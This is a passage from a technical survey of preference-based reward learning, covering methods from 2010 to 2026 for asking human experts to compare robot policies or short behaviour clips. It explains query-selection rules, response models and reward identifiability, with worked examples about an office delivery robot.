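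The posterior combines these probabilities with a normal prior on the policy's parameters. Wilson and colleagues sample from it with Hybrid Monte Carlo, which uses the slope of the posterior to move towards probable policies instead of stepping in random directions. Calculating the slope requires simulating clips from each candidate policy, so the learner needs a good simulator. The learner then adopts the sampled policy with the highest posterior probability.

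They also propose two ways to choose questions. The first, query by disagreement, samples a starting state, draws two policies from the posterior, and estimates how far apart the policies' clips would be. If the distance exceeds about 1.64σ, the learner shows the expert a clip from each policy. An expert whose target was one of the two policies would then pick the right clip about 95% of the time, as long as that policy always behaves the same way. If no starting state exceeds the threshold after a set number of attempts, the learner uses the one with the largest estimated distance.

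Expected belief change is more selective. It generates many candidate questions and estimates how much each would change the posterior, averaged over the two possible answers:

Σ P(answer) × ∫ |P(θ | data) − P(θ | data and answer)| dθ

With only two equally likely target policies, this is the difference between an answer's probabilities under the two. A question that gets the answer "clip 1" with probability 0.9 under one policy and 0.2 under the other scores 0.7, while one with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 scores 0.1. Unlike expected utility of selection, the rule counts every change in belief equally, even when the belief concerns situations that hardly affect performance.

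Wilson and colleagues tested both rules on four standard control problems. They simulated the expert using a hand-designed target policy and the same response model that the learner assumed.

| Problem | Policy parameters | Steps per clip | Effect of choosing the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swing a two-part robot into a handstand) | 12 | 10 | Slight, since 25 random questions were enough |
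| Mountain car | 16 | 10 | 50 questions chosen by belief change did as well as more than 500 random ones |
| Cart-pole (balance a pole on a moving cart) | 12 | 10 or 20 (the paper gives both) | Large |
| Bicycle balancing | 100 | 300 | Slight |

The learner found the target policy on all four problems, even with random questions. But random questions worked badly on the mountain car and cart-pole, because many different parameter settings produce nearly the same behaviour and the expert often saw two almost identical clips. On the bicycle, Wilson and colleagues started every clip close to balance, since from most other positions the rider falls whatever the policy does. This made good and bad policies easy to tell apart even in random clips. Expected belief change did slightly better than query by disagreement on every problem except the bicycle, but took about ten times as much computation.

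These tests show that the inference works when the response model is correct. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues closely followed this method in how they asked people about clips, but wrote that it was unclear whether the earlier method could handle complex tasks or real human answers.

### When the expert makes mistakes

APRIL did not account for wrong answers, on the grounds that some weights would always fit all of a small number of rankings. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag found this too optimistic in trials on a real robot, reported in *On-board Robot Interactive Training* (2013). The expert sometimes had no preference between two equally bad runs, so the paper added "neither better nor worse" as a possible answer. It also introduced a response model that *Programming by Feedback* later used.

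The model assumes a threshold δ. When two runs differ in value by more than δ, the expert always picks the better one. Below the threshold, the probability of picking it falls in a straight line from 1 to one half as the difference shrinks to zero. The threshold can vary from answer to answer, and every value between 0 and a maximum M is equally likely. Averaging over the threshold gives

P(first run preferred) = ½ + (z / 2M) × (1 + ln(M / |z|))

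where z is the value of the first run minus the value of the second, for differences no larger than M.

With M = 2, the manager picks route B over route A, whose value is 0.4 lower, with probability 0.76. M is easier to choose than the logistic model's β because it is in the same units as value. But the model gives mistakes zero probability when the difference in value exceeds M, so one such mistake still permanently rules out the true weights. Christiano and colleagues later allowed for random answers, which avoids this problem.

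In *Interactive Robot Education* (2013), Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag acted as the experts themselves. A small wheeled robot had to line up with another robot, which it could see by its lights. In all five trials, it reached the goal after five answers. In one trial, the expert mistakenly preferred a run that had spent much less time at the goal. The weight on "nothing in sight" then became the largest and the robot went astray, but it recovered one round later. The sample was small and the method's inventors were the judges, but this was the only test in the early work with clearly human answers.

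*Programming by Feedback* examined what happens when the learner misjudges the expert's reliability. Akrour and colleagues used a grid of 25 squares and a simulated user, and varied both the user's true M and the M that the learner assumed. When the true M was 0.25, the user made more mistakes with a distrustful learner that assumed 1 than with one that assumed 0.25. This was because the distrustful learner improved slowly, so it kept showing the user poor runs that were hard to tell apart.

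The researchers concluded that a good start matters because early progress makes later questions easier to answer. However, they designed the simulated user to err more often on close comparisons, and they never tested a learner that overestimated the user's reliability. The result therefore supports estimating reliability accurately but doesn't justify assuming that experts are reliable.

They also compared their results with those of Wilson and colleagues. Their learner balanced the cart-pole after two answers on average, against about 15 for the earlier method, and the bicycle after 15 answers, against about 20. Counting answers understates the effort that long runs require. A full bicycle run lasts 30,000 steps, whereas 20 pairs of 300-step clips total 12,000. The 2014 cart-pole problem was also simpler, because the learner only had to control the pole's angle, while the 2012 version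 also penalised letting the cart leave the centre.

In another test, the humanoid robot Nao had to reach a target posture, such as a raised hand. It needed 10 answers from the expert when there were 13 states and 24 when there were 20.

### A policy, a policy value or a reward

Wilson and colleagues infer a policy, while Akrour and colleagues estimate the value of a policy from the runs it produces. Neither group tries to recover the reward function. That makes little difference while the environment stays the same, but Wirth and colleagues describe the reward function as a compact definition of the task that can transfer to other settings.

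Suppose the learner has worked out that the manager's target policy is to take route B. Building work then slows the service corridor, and B's totals for speed and quiet fall from (3, 6) to (1, 6). With the manager's speed weight of 0.4, B is now worth 4.0, while A is still worth 4.4. A learner that knows the weights recalculates and switches to A, but one that knows only the policy keeps taking B and loses 0.4 on every trip. If the corridor closes altogether, the policy doesn't rank the other routes.

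The learner could ask the manager new questions. It could also treat the inferred policy as a demonstrator and apply inverse reinforcement learning to it, but this brings back the ambiguity that Ng and Russell described.

An estimate of policy value is easier to reuse. Akrour and colleagues' weights apply to behaviour rather than to the network that produces it, so they can be used with a different kind of controller. After the building work, the robot could try each route and score it with the old weights. This works only if its sensor readings still fall into familiar clusters, because new clusters start with a weight of zero.

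Akrour and colleagues explain that if each cluster corresponds to one true state of the environment, its weight can serve as the reward for that state, and the robot can plan with it. The maze doesn't meet this condition because places that look alike share a cluster, so the robot can't predict what an action will lead to from the current cluster alone. The weights also depend on which runs the expert has seen. During the wheeled robot's training, states between the start and the goal gained weight at first, when reaching them was an achievement, and lost it once better runs went further.

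The choice also affects which step takes the most computation. With a posterior over policies, the learner has a policy it can run immediately, but it has to simulate many clips to update the posterior after each answer. A posterior over value weights takes little computation to update, but the learner then has to search for a policy that scores well under those weights.

Even a method that infers rewards can learn only about trade-offs that arise in its environment. How an environment responds to actions determines which trajectories are possible and which features they can show, so *CRED* (2026) varies the environment as well as the trajectories it asks about. In navigation tests on real street maps, an earlier version, *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025), learned reward weights that worked better in new environments than those from previous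 methods.

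## Asking people to choose between whole policies, 2010 to 2026

A robot that can ask only a few questions should choose the ones that most improve what it does next. In 2009, Regan and Boutilier mentioned comparing whole policies as a possible query, although they used questions about single rewards. Over the next eight years, a group at the University of Michigan came to policy comparisons a different way, by asking which question helps a robot most if it can ask only one.

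### What an answer is worth

Cohn, Maxim and colleagues (2010), in *Selecting Operator Queries using Expected Myopic Gain*, consider a robot whose human operator is too busy to supervise it. The robot has a probability distribution over the decision processes it might be facing, because it is unsure of the rewards or of what its actions do. If it asks question q and hears answer o, its gain is

Gain(q, o) = E[ V(new policy) | o ] − E[ V(old policy) | o ]

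Both averages use what the robot believes after the answer. This matters because an answer can lower the value the robot expects from its original plan. Suppose the office robot can take route A, with totals of 8 for speed and 2 for quiet, or route B, with 3 and 6, and thinks speed weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 equally likely. It plans to take A, which it expects to be worth 5.0. The manager then says that B is better, which leaves only the weights 0.2 and 0.4. The robot now expects 5.1 from B, only 0.1 more than it expected from A before asking. But it now expects only 3.8 from A, so the gain from the answer is 1.3.

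Expected myopic gain averages this quantity over the possible answers. Here it is 0.65, because the answer "A" is equally likely and would have produced no gain. This measure is the same as the value of information that Chajewska and colleagues used for medical interviews. The robot asks the question with the highest expected gain after subtracting the cost of the operator's time, and asks nothing if the result is negative for every question.

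"Myopic" means that the rule looks only one question ahead. Cohn and colleagues proved that it picks the best question when the robot can ask once and must then keep to the resulting policy. They tested it with simulated operators in a grid of nine states, where the robot could ask what an action does in a given state. The chosen question gained 0.715 on average, compared with 0.382 for a random question and 0.740 for the best single question in hindsight. Choosing two questions in sequence gained 1.17, slightly less than the best fixed pair. When the questions concerned rewards, the same procedure gained 2.31, compared with 2.13 for the best fixed pair, because the second question could depend on the first answer.

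A robot can also ask too soon. Cohn and colleagues had the robot delay its question while every possible answer would lead to the same next action. This raised the gain from questions about actions to 0.869, because by the time the robot asked, it knew which dangerous state it was near. Waiting made no difference for questions about rewards, because the robot needs that information from the start to plan its route.

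Few operators could state a transition probability, so Cohn, Durfee and Singh switched to asking them "What would you do in this state?" in *Comparing Action-Query Strategies in Semi-Autonomous Agents* (2011). The robot treats the answer as one demonstrated action and updates its beliefs using Ramachandran and Amir's likelihood. In the rival method, active sampling, the robot asks about the state where the operator's action is most uncertain. Cohn and colleagues compared the two methods in a gridworld with 441 states and 2,500 possible reward functions.

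With a discount factor of 0.2, only the first few steps count, and active sampling did about as well as random questions because it ignores when a decision will come up. Expected gain did better, and led to questions about states near the start. It also did better with a discount factor of 0.999, where it led to questions about where the robot should settle in the long run. At 0.99, active sampling was ahead after the fourth and fifth questions, since choosing the best single question each time does not always produce the best series.

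### Why questions about policies are enough

Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2017) applied an earlier result to robots in *Approximately-Optimal Queries for Planning in Reward-Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*. The result is that no single question with k possible answers beats asking for the best of k well-chosen decisions. A robot decides between policies, so it can limit itself to policy queries. The reasoning is the same as for shortlists. If the robot instead offers the policies it would follow after each possible answer, and the operator chooses freely among them, the outcome is at least as good.

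Suppose the office robot asks the manager whether the speed weight is above 0.7, then takes A after "yes" and B after "no". Its expected value is 5.3. If it instead asks the manager to choose between A and B, its expected value is 5.65, because a manager with a speed weight of 0.6 now gets A.

The argument requires an operator who makes no mistakes and a robot that asks only one question. It also compares questions by their number of possible answers, without accounting for the effort of answering them. Choosing between two policies and saying whether one reward exceeds 0.5 both allow two possible answers, but choosing between policies may take a person far longer.

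Finding the best set of k policies is hard because a decision process has exponentially many policies. Zhang and colleagues therefore build the set greedily, as Viappiani and Boutilier did with products. They start with the policy that has the highest average value over a finite list of candidate reward functions, then repeatedly add the policy that most raises the set's expected utility of selection. The office robot would start with A. It would then add B, which raises the expected utility of selection by 0.65, compared with 0.3 for E (2, 5) and 0.1 for D (6, 3).

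The robot cannot try every policy in a real decision process, so Zhang and colleagues find the next policy by solving an optimisation problem. Its unknowns are the new policy's visitation frequencies and, for each candidate reward function, a yes-or-no variable recording whether the new policy beats the existing ones under that function. In the worst case, the computation can grow exponentially with the number of candidate reward functions, but only polynomially with the number of states and actions.

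The finished set is worth at least 1 − ((k − 1)/k)ᵏ times as much as the best possible set, which is 75% for two policies and about 70% for three. This guarantee is weaker than it looks, because it applies to the total value and not to the gain from asking. If the best pair is worth 5.65, the guaranteed value is 4.24, which is less than the 5.0 the robot can expect without asking anything.

In practice the greedy sets came much closer than that. Zhang and colleagues tested them on a robot that moves north through a grid of 5 by 30 squares and collects rocks. Each candidate reward function rewards collecting some rocks and penalizes collecting the rest. The greedy questions were nearly as good as the best possible ones and took far less time to compute. Drawing 50 random sets of sensible policies and keeping the best worked about as well, except when one candidate had rewards of 5 and the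 others had rewards of 1. Random draws then tended to miss the policy that collects the few valuable rocks.

### From policies to runs

Zhang and colleagues doubted that operators could compare policies covering every state, so their robot asks about short runs instead. It looks for the question whose answer best predicts which policy the operator would have chosen, and uses conditional entropy to measure the remaining uncertainty. If policies A and B are equally likely choices before the question, the uncertainty is one bit. An answer that makes one of them 90% likely leaves 0.47 bits, while an answer that makes it 60% likely leaves 0.97.

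For each policy in the target question, the robot picks a candidate reward function under which that policy beats the others, then shows a short run of the best policy for that candidate. It does not show the target policies because each is a compromise between several reward functions and may not resemble anything an operator wants. The simulated operators picked the run closest to what they would have done, as in the work of Wilson and colleagues.

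With two runs per question, this projection beat both of Wilson and colleagues' rules, expected belief change and query by disagreement. A driving test with five candidate drivers shows why. One nice driver avoided other cars, a nasty one hit them, a dangerous one swerved at the last moment, and two other nice drivers preferred the leftmost or the rightmost lane. Query by disagreement chose the runs furthest apart, in the leftmost and rightmost lanes. The operator's answer would reveal their preferred lane but not whether they want a collision, which matters far more.

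The advantage shrank as the number of runs per question grew, because a question with many options reveals a lot however the robot picks them. Runs also became a poorer substitute for policies, since with ten candidates and eight options, the robot could hardly find eight runs from one starting state that were as informative as eight policies. When the robot could ask many two-way questions, rules that halve the remaining candidates, as expected belief change roughly does, could do as well or better.

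### Measuring how much better one policy is

In *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback*, Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2023) return to comparing whole policies and ask several questions in a row. Each user has hidden, non-negative weights on k objectives. The user names the better of two policies if their values differ by more than a threshold ε, and otherwise says they are indistinguishable.

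The queries compare whole policies because single runs can mislead. Suppose one of the robot's policies relies on an erratic lift. Half its runs are worth 9 to the manager and half are worth 1, so it averages 5.0, slightly more than a steady policy whose runs are all worth 4.8. If the good runs were worth only 6, the average would be 3.5, much less than the steady policy. In both cases, a manager who watches one run of each policy will pick the one with the lift half the time. A learner that counts these answers as votes for policies cannot distinguish the two cases, but one that knows the feature totals of every run can still use the answers to estimate the weights.

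The method of Shao and colleagues first finds the best policy for each objective alone and asks the user for their favourite, which becomes the benchmark. With small enough ε, the benchmark is worth at least 1/(2k) of the best achievable value. The learner then adds policies whose totals point in new directions, without asking the user any questions, until these totals span those of every possible policy in the environment.

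A plain comparison shows which of two policies is better but not by how much. To measure the ratio of their values, the learner mixes one policy with a "do nothing" policy that earns zero on every objective. Suppose A and B are the robot's only routes, and the manager's hidden weights are 0.4 for speed and 0.6 for quiet, so A is worth 4.4 and B 4.8. With a threshold of 0.12, the manager prefers B, which becomes the benchmark. The learner then asks the manager to choose between A and "B with probability p, otherwise nothing", and searches for a tie by repeatedly halving the range of p.

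| p | Value of the mixture | Value of A | Manager's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 4.4 | A |
| 0.75 | 3.6 | 4.4 | A |
| 0.875 | 4.2 | 4.4 | A |
| 0.9375 | 4.5 | 4.4 | Indistinguishable |

The learner concludes that A is worth 0.9375 times as much as B:

8w₁ + 2w₂ = 0.9375 × (3w₁ + 6w₂)

This simplifies to 5.1875w₁ = 3.625w₂. If the weights sum to one, w₁ is about 0.41 and w₂ is about 0.59. A tie at any value of p here would have put the speed weight between 0.386 and 0.414, whereas comparing A and B directly shows only that it is below 0.44. The procedure is the standard gamble of decision analysis, with policies in place of medical outcomes. With more objectives, the learner measures one ratio for each further policy and solves the resulting equations together.

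The number of questions grows in proportion to k log(k/ε), so a user who can detect differences a thousand times smaller needs to answer only about ten more questions per objective. The guarantee on the loss improves much more slowly. The loss is at most a constant times

(√k + 1)^(d + 14/3) × ε^(1/3)

where d is the number of independent directions among the policies' totals. Because of the cube root, halving the guaranteed loss requires a user who can detect differences eight times smaller. Shao and colleagues leave open whether a better method could avoid this. The first factor is about 360 for two objectives and about 540,000 for six.

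A second version of the method replaces that factor with k^(13/6), which is about 4.5 for two objectives and 49 for six. It ignores directions in which no remaining policy can gain or lose much, because a poor estimate of the weights there does little harm. The learner has to set the threshold for "much" in advance, which requires a rough value of ε. It can get one by asking the user to compare the benchmark with a diluted copy of itself. The manager would not notice the difference if the dilution removed less than 0.12 of B's 4.8, or 2.5%.

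The learner can reuse most of the computation across users. Only k policies can become the benchmark, so it builds at most k sets of further policies, however many users it serves. For each new user, it asks its questions and then plans once with the estimated weights. But every user must answer the full series of questions because the method, unlike one with a hierarchical prior, does not use one person's answers to predict another's.

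### Showing a policy as a few runs

Shao and colleagues point out that nobody can judge how safe a car is from a long table of states and actions. They propose showing each policy as a weighted trajectory set, which is a set of at most k + 1 of its possible runs, each with a probability. The weighted average of these runs' totals exactly equals the policy's expected totals. In their example, one route to the airport takes 40 minutes nine times out of ten but three hours if there is an accident, while the subway always takes an hour.

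Carathéodory's theorem guarantees that such a set exists. Any weighted average of points in k dimensions is also a weighted average of at most k + 1 of those points. Route A's average of (8, 2) might come from thousands of different runs, but two could be enough to produce it, such as one that scores (6, 5) with weight 1/3 and one that scores (9, 0.5) with weight 2/3.

Listing all the runs first would take far too long, so the learner starts with one-step runs and reduces them to k + 1. It then repeatedly extends each run by one step in every possible way and reduces them again, until the runs reach full length. At each stage it includes the average value still to come after the last step, so the total stays exact.

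A random sample of runs would be easier to produce but can miss rare events. If one run in 10,000 ends in a crash, a sample of 100 runs will contain no crash about 99% of the time, so a user who cares only about safety will usually see no difference between a safe policy and a dangerous one. The weighted set preserves the average number of crashes, but the user may have to judge a crash that has a very small probability.

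### What perfect answers leave open

Even if a person could compare every pair of policies in an environment without error, some reward functions would still be impossible to tell apart. For example, multiplying every reward by the same positive number changes no decision, so the person's answers cannot reveal it.

A less obvious change is potential shaping, which assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state and changes the reward for moving from s to s′:

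R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole run, the extra terms add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Each potential appears once with a plus and once with a minus, except the first, so the sum is −Φ(s₀). This depends only on where the run starts, so every policy's value changes by the same amount and the order of the policies stays the same. For example, suppose the carpeted lift lobby has a potential of 10 and all other states have zero, with γ = 0.9. Entering the lobby then earns an extra 9, and leaving it one step later takes away 10, which discounting reduces to 9. Regan and Boutilier worried that people would credit the lobby with the value of the places the lift goes to. Policy comparisons cannot show whether the reward function contains such a credit, but the credit does not change which policy is best.

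The third change matters only if the reward depends on what happens after an action. Suppose the robot calls a lift that comes half the time. One manager's reward is 1 if it comes and 0 if it doesn't, another's is the reverse, and a third's is 0.5 either way. Calling the lift is worth 0.5 on average to all three, so they rank all policies identically.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, state that these three kinds of change, alone or combined, are the only ones that preserve the order of all policies. The reason is easiest to see from the mixtures. Comparing mixtures of policies fixes their values completely, apart from the scale and a constant. So if R and R′ give the same order, then for some positive number c, the difference D = R′ − cR gives every policy the same value. Let W(s) be the total of D from state s onwards. No action can change that total, because a policy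 that reached s and took a better action would be worth more than the others. Hence, for every action,

W(s) = E[ D(s, a, s′) + γW(s′) ]

Moving W(s′) to the other side gives W(s) − γE[W(s′)] for the average of D, which is potential shaping with Φ = −W. Only the average over next states is fixed, which allows the differences between the three managers.

An optimal demonstration leaves much more open, even if it shows all the best actions in every state. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) describes exactly which reward functions fit it. The states can have any values, as long as the best actions get exactly the reward that produces those values and every other action gets less than it would need to produce them, by any amount. The demonstration therefore shows that the other actions are worse but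 not how much worse.

In an environment with ten states and five actions, a reward function that depends only on the state and action has 50 values. Perfect policy comparisons leave 11 numbers undetermined, the ten potentials and the scale. A perfect demonstration with one best action per state constrains the 50 values only through inequalities, and all of them can still vary within those limits.

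Demonstrations by someone who makes mistakes can reveal more, provided the learner knows exactly how the mistakes arise. According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), softmax demonstrations with a known inverse temperature determine the reward function up to potential shaping and the redistribution of reward among next states. They even determine the reward's scale, because the frequency of each mistake depends on how much reward it loses. These results depend on the softmax formula being right.

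The leftover ambiguity doesn't matter while the robot stays in the same environment. But if engineers repair the lift so that it always comes, calling it is worth 1 to the first manager, 0.5 to the second and 0 to the third. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever an action's effects change, a reward function that fits all the old data can give that action any average reward. Learning in several environments can reduce the ambiguity.

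Comparing individual runs would also have distinguished the three managers, because the learner could show one run in which the lift comes and one in which it doesn't. No policy in the original building can guarantee either outcome. So the best question for choosing a policy now may not be the best for learning a reward function to use elsewhere.

When the reward is a weighted sum of known features, comparisons leave much less of it undetermined. For the office robot, A and B are enough to determine both weights apart from their scale. But if wheel wear were a third feature and always equalled the speed total, no comparison in this building could show how the manager divides the weight between wear and speed. Comparisons in a building with smoother floors might, because the two totals could differ there.

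### When the assumptions fail

Zhang and colleagues and Shao and colleagues both assume that the learner knows how the environment responds to its actions. Suppose the robot has route A's totals as (8, 2), but the manager knows that roadworks have cut the speed total to 7. A is now worth 4.0 to the manager, so the tie with diluted B comes at p = 0.83. The robot combines this ratio with its outdated totals, so its error about the route makes it underestimate the manager's speed weight as 0.35 instead of 0.40. Shao and colleagues suggest learning a model of the environment first and accepting that the model's errors will add to the loss.

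The mixtures also depend on the value given to "nothing". The mathematics sets it to zero, but an undelivered parcel may be worth −10 to the manager. If so, the search ends at p = 0.97 and gives a speed weight of 0.43. This distorts comparisons between other routes but does not change the choice between A and B.

Attitudes to risk cause larger errors. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, warn that response models are never fully accurate, since people are often sensitive to risk and don't discount the future at a constant rate. Suppose a route is worth half as much as B, so the tie should come at p = 0.5. A cautious manager who judges gambles by the square root of their value will call it a tie only at p = 0.71. The learner then overestimates the route's value by about 40%.

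Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred rewards, and better models reduced those errors. Their analysis concerns demonstrations, but a learner that queries people for comparisons has the same problem. A policy query might make it worse, because people must judge probabilities directly to answer it.

The search by halving cannot recover from a wrong answer either. If the manager mistakenly prefers the mixture at p = 0.5, the learner never again offers a larger p. Its later offers approach 0.5, where the mixture is worth 2.4 and A is worth 4.4, so it never reaches a tie. The search also ends, by design, with a question close to a tie, where people are least reliable. The threshold allows for this only if the user recognises every near-tie. A Bayesian learner could offer the same mixtures and use a response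 model to allow for mistakes, but it would lose the guarantee.

People may also struggle to understand the policies they are shown. With six objectives, each weighted set can contain seven runs, so a person may have to watch 14 clips and keep 14 probabilities in mind to answer one question. Zhang and colleagues' short runs are easier to judge, but their operators were simulated, and Shao and colleagues' guarantees are theorems about an ideal user. Neither paper therefore shows how well a real manager would answer.

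### When the expert cannot choose

A person may also decline to pick an option because each is better in a different way. Researchers often discard such answers, as Christiano and colleagues did. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, treat these answers as information about where the person's objectives conflict. Their expert compares two trajectories and can answer that the first is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable.

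The expert has a separate utility for each of d objectives. If δ is the list of differences in utility between the two trajectories, each answer gets a score:

- first is better: (δ₁ + … + δ_d) / 2
- second is better: −(δ₁ + … + δ_d) / 2
- equally good: a
- incomparable: c√d × sd(δ) + b

Here sd is the standard deviation, which is large when the objectives disagree. The parameters a and b set how readily the expert gives the last two answers, and c sets how sensitive the expert is to conflict. The probability of each answer is proportional to the exponential of its score. With one objective and only the first two answers, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

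Suppose the manager judges three runs. One has the totals of A, one has the totals of B, and the third, C, goes through the lift lobby and has totals of (9, 7). Each unit of speed has a utility of 0.4 and each unit of quiet 0.6. In utility, B is 2.0 worse than A on speed and 2.4 better on quiet, while C is 0.4 better than A on speed and 3.0 better on quiet. With a = 0.1, b = 0 and c = 0.5, the probabilities are as follows.

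| Pair | First is better | Second is better | Equally good | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B and A | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| C and A | 0.59 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.27 |

The model still gives a 27% chance that the manager finds C and A incomparable, although C is better on both objectives, because the standard deviation measures how far apart the differences are and ignores whether they have the same sign. With two or three objectives, some values of c always make a clear preference more likely than incomparability when one policy is better on every objective, but with four or more, no value of c that meets the model's other requirements guarantees this.

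Learning from the fourth answer, "incomparable", is harder than learning from ordinary preferences. With one objective, the usual measure of how badly a model fits the answers is convex, or bowl-shaped, so a learner that keeps moving downhill finds the best fit. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no reasonable model of all four answers makes this measure convex. "Incomparable" is a likely answer when the first run is either much faster and much noisier or much slower and much quieter. Halfway between these cases the runs are equal, and the answer is unlikely. The measure for an "incomparable" answer is therefore low in both cases and high between them, which is impossible for a convex function.

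The learner may therefore settle on a fit that is not the best. The guarantee for such a fit contains an error term that grows with the share of incomparable answers and does not shrink with more data. Drago and colleagues give a procedure that finds the best fit for two objectives, but they leave the case of three objectives open.

Even unlimited answers don't fully reveal the objectives. The learner can always recover the sum of the utilities, and so find the policy that maximizes it. With two objectives, it can also recover each one, except for which is which and how strongly they differ. With three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives explain the same answers equally well. When the learner then looks for policies that no other policy beats on every objective, its results are guaranteed less strongly with three objectives and not at all with more.

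The difference between "equally good" and "incomparable" also matters for Shao and colleagues' search, which stops at the first tie. The first mixture, with p = 0.5, has totals of (1.5, 3), while A has (8, 2). A manager who can't weigh so much speed against a little extra quiet might say that they are equally good. The learner would then infer that A is worth half as much as B and set the speed weight at 0.13. If only routes D and E were available, it would send the robot along E, although D is worth 0.4 more to this manager. If the manager could answer "I can't choose" separately, the learner would keep searching.

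## Comparing short stretches of behaviour, 2017 to 2026

People will not answer many questions if they have to watch fourteen runs before choosing between two policies. Most researchers since 2017 have therefore shown people two short clips at a time, as Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli had done with simulated experts. The learner usually gets less information from an answer about clips than from one about policies, so its choice of clips matters more.

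### Why clips took over

Short clips are attractive mainly because people can compare them quickly. Christiano and colleagues hired contractors to compare clips of one to two seconds, and each comparison took three to five seconds on average. Their experiments used about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour and colleagues had needed with whole runs, but less than ten times as much human time.

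People need a moment to understand what they are looking at, so very short clips waste some of their time. Beyond a certain length, the time per answer grew in proportion to the clip's length. Christiano and colleagues tried to use the shortest clips for which this was true. Longer clips helped more per answer but less per frame. Hejna and Sadigh (2023) add in *Inverse Preference Learning* that longer clips can also make the answers less reliable.

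Short clips also make it easier to tell why a person preferred one to the other. If the office manager prefers one ten-minute delivery to another, the reason could be any moment in either, but there are few moments to consider in a two-second clip. The learner can also cut clips from runs it is already doing, while Wilson and colleagues had to restart their simulator in a chosen state. But these clips usually begin in different situations, so the manager may prefer one because of where it starts rather than what the robot did.

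### What a clip leaves out

Rare events are usually missing from the comparisons, as they are from a small random sample of runs. If the delivery robot bumps into someone in one of every 10,000 clips, 700 questions that each compare two randomly chosen clips have only a 13% chance of including a collision.

A clip can also end before the consequences of the behaviour it shows. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give the example of a car speeding towards a brick wall. One clip ends just before the crash. In another, the car avoids a crash but scrapes the wall. The usual response model adds up the rewards within each clip, so it predicts that people will prefer the first, because nothing bad has happened in it yet.

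People sometimes can't tell what is happening in a short clip. Christiano and colleagues' learner never got past the first level of the video game Qbert when it was trained on human answers, and they thought this might be because the game's clips are confusing.

### Choosing clips for the information in the answer

The Bayesian method keeps a posterior over the reward weights, usually as a set of samples. It picks a pair of clips, updates the posterior with the answer, and repeats. Sadigh and colleagues chose pairs by volume removal in 2017. If the posterior is a volume spread over the possible weights, an answer removes part of it, because Bayes' rule multiplies each weight vector's share by the probability of that answer. Before rescaling, the part that remains is P(answer), so the expected part removed is

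1 − Σ P(answer)²

This is highest when the learner assigns both answers equal probability. In a simulated driving task, the method converged on the correct reward faster than methods that did not choose their questions.

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, found a flaw in this rule. Two identical clips get the highest possible score, since the answer is a coin toss, but the answer reveals nothing. They replaced volume removal with information gain:

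I = H(answer) − E[ H(answer | w) ]

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. For two possible answers with probabilities p and 1 − p, it is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 1 for a fair coin toss and 0 when the answer is certain. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will say. The second is how unsure the person would be of their answer, averaged over the weights they might have. The difference equals the expected drop in the entropy of the posterior over the weights.

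Suppose the robot again assigns equal probability to speed weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and shows one run with the totals of A and one with those of B. As before, the manager says "B" with probability 0.90, 0.60, 0.20 or 0.04, depending on the weight. The average probability is 0.43, which has an entropy of 0.99 bits. The four individual probabilities have entropies of 0.47, 0.97, 0.72 and 0.24 bits, which average 0.60. The expected gain is the difference, 0.39 bits.

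The robot could instead show two runs along the service corridor that differ by only 0.1 on each feature, or compare A with a run through the carpeted lobby (C).

| Pair shown | Robot's uncertainty | Manager's average uncertainty | Information gain | Volume removal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (8, 2) and B (3, 6) | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.491 |
| (3.1, 5.9) and (3, 6) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.0004 | 0.500 |
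| C (9, 7) and A (8, 2) | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.121 |

Volume removal favours asking about the two corridor runs, which the manager can hardly tell apart. Information gain ranks that question last because the manager would be guessing, and it gives the comparison of C and A a low score because the robot can already predict the answer. Bıyık and colleagues explain that volume removal had worked in earlier experiments only because the search for the highest-scoring question usually got stuck at one that scored lower but was more useful.

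Information gain, like expected belief change, counts knowledge that would not change the robot's behaviour. Bıyık and colleagues note in the APReL paper that when a robot only needs to find the best trajectory, rules designed to find it need fewer answers.

The 2019 paper also assigns each question a cost in bits, and the robot stops asking when no question's expected information gain exceeds its cost. With a cost of 0.4 bits, the robot would not ask about A and B. The paper argues that this rule is optimal because one answer can only reduce the information another adds. But the proof adds up the gains from a list of questions fixed in advance. A first question whose expected gain is below its cost can still be worth asking if its answer shows what to ask next, as in Boutilier's problem with seven outcomes.

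The person has to wait while the computer chooses each question. Preparing ten questions at once reduces the waiting, but the ten rated most informative tend to be nearly identical. The APReL library therefore includes a method called successive elimination. It starts from a larger set of highly rated questions, finds the two most similar, discards the less informative one, and repeats until ten are left.

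### What people made of the chosen questions

Bıyık and colleagues tested both rules on people in 2019. Fifteen people answered questions about a simulated car and a simulated robot that tosses objects into baskets, and 12 answered questions about a real robot arm. In each task, everyone answered 15 questions chosen by each rule, in random order and without knowing which rule had chosen each question. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks. In both simulations, volume removal produced significantly more pairs that people couldn't tell apart.

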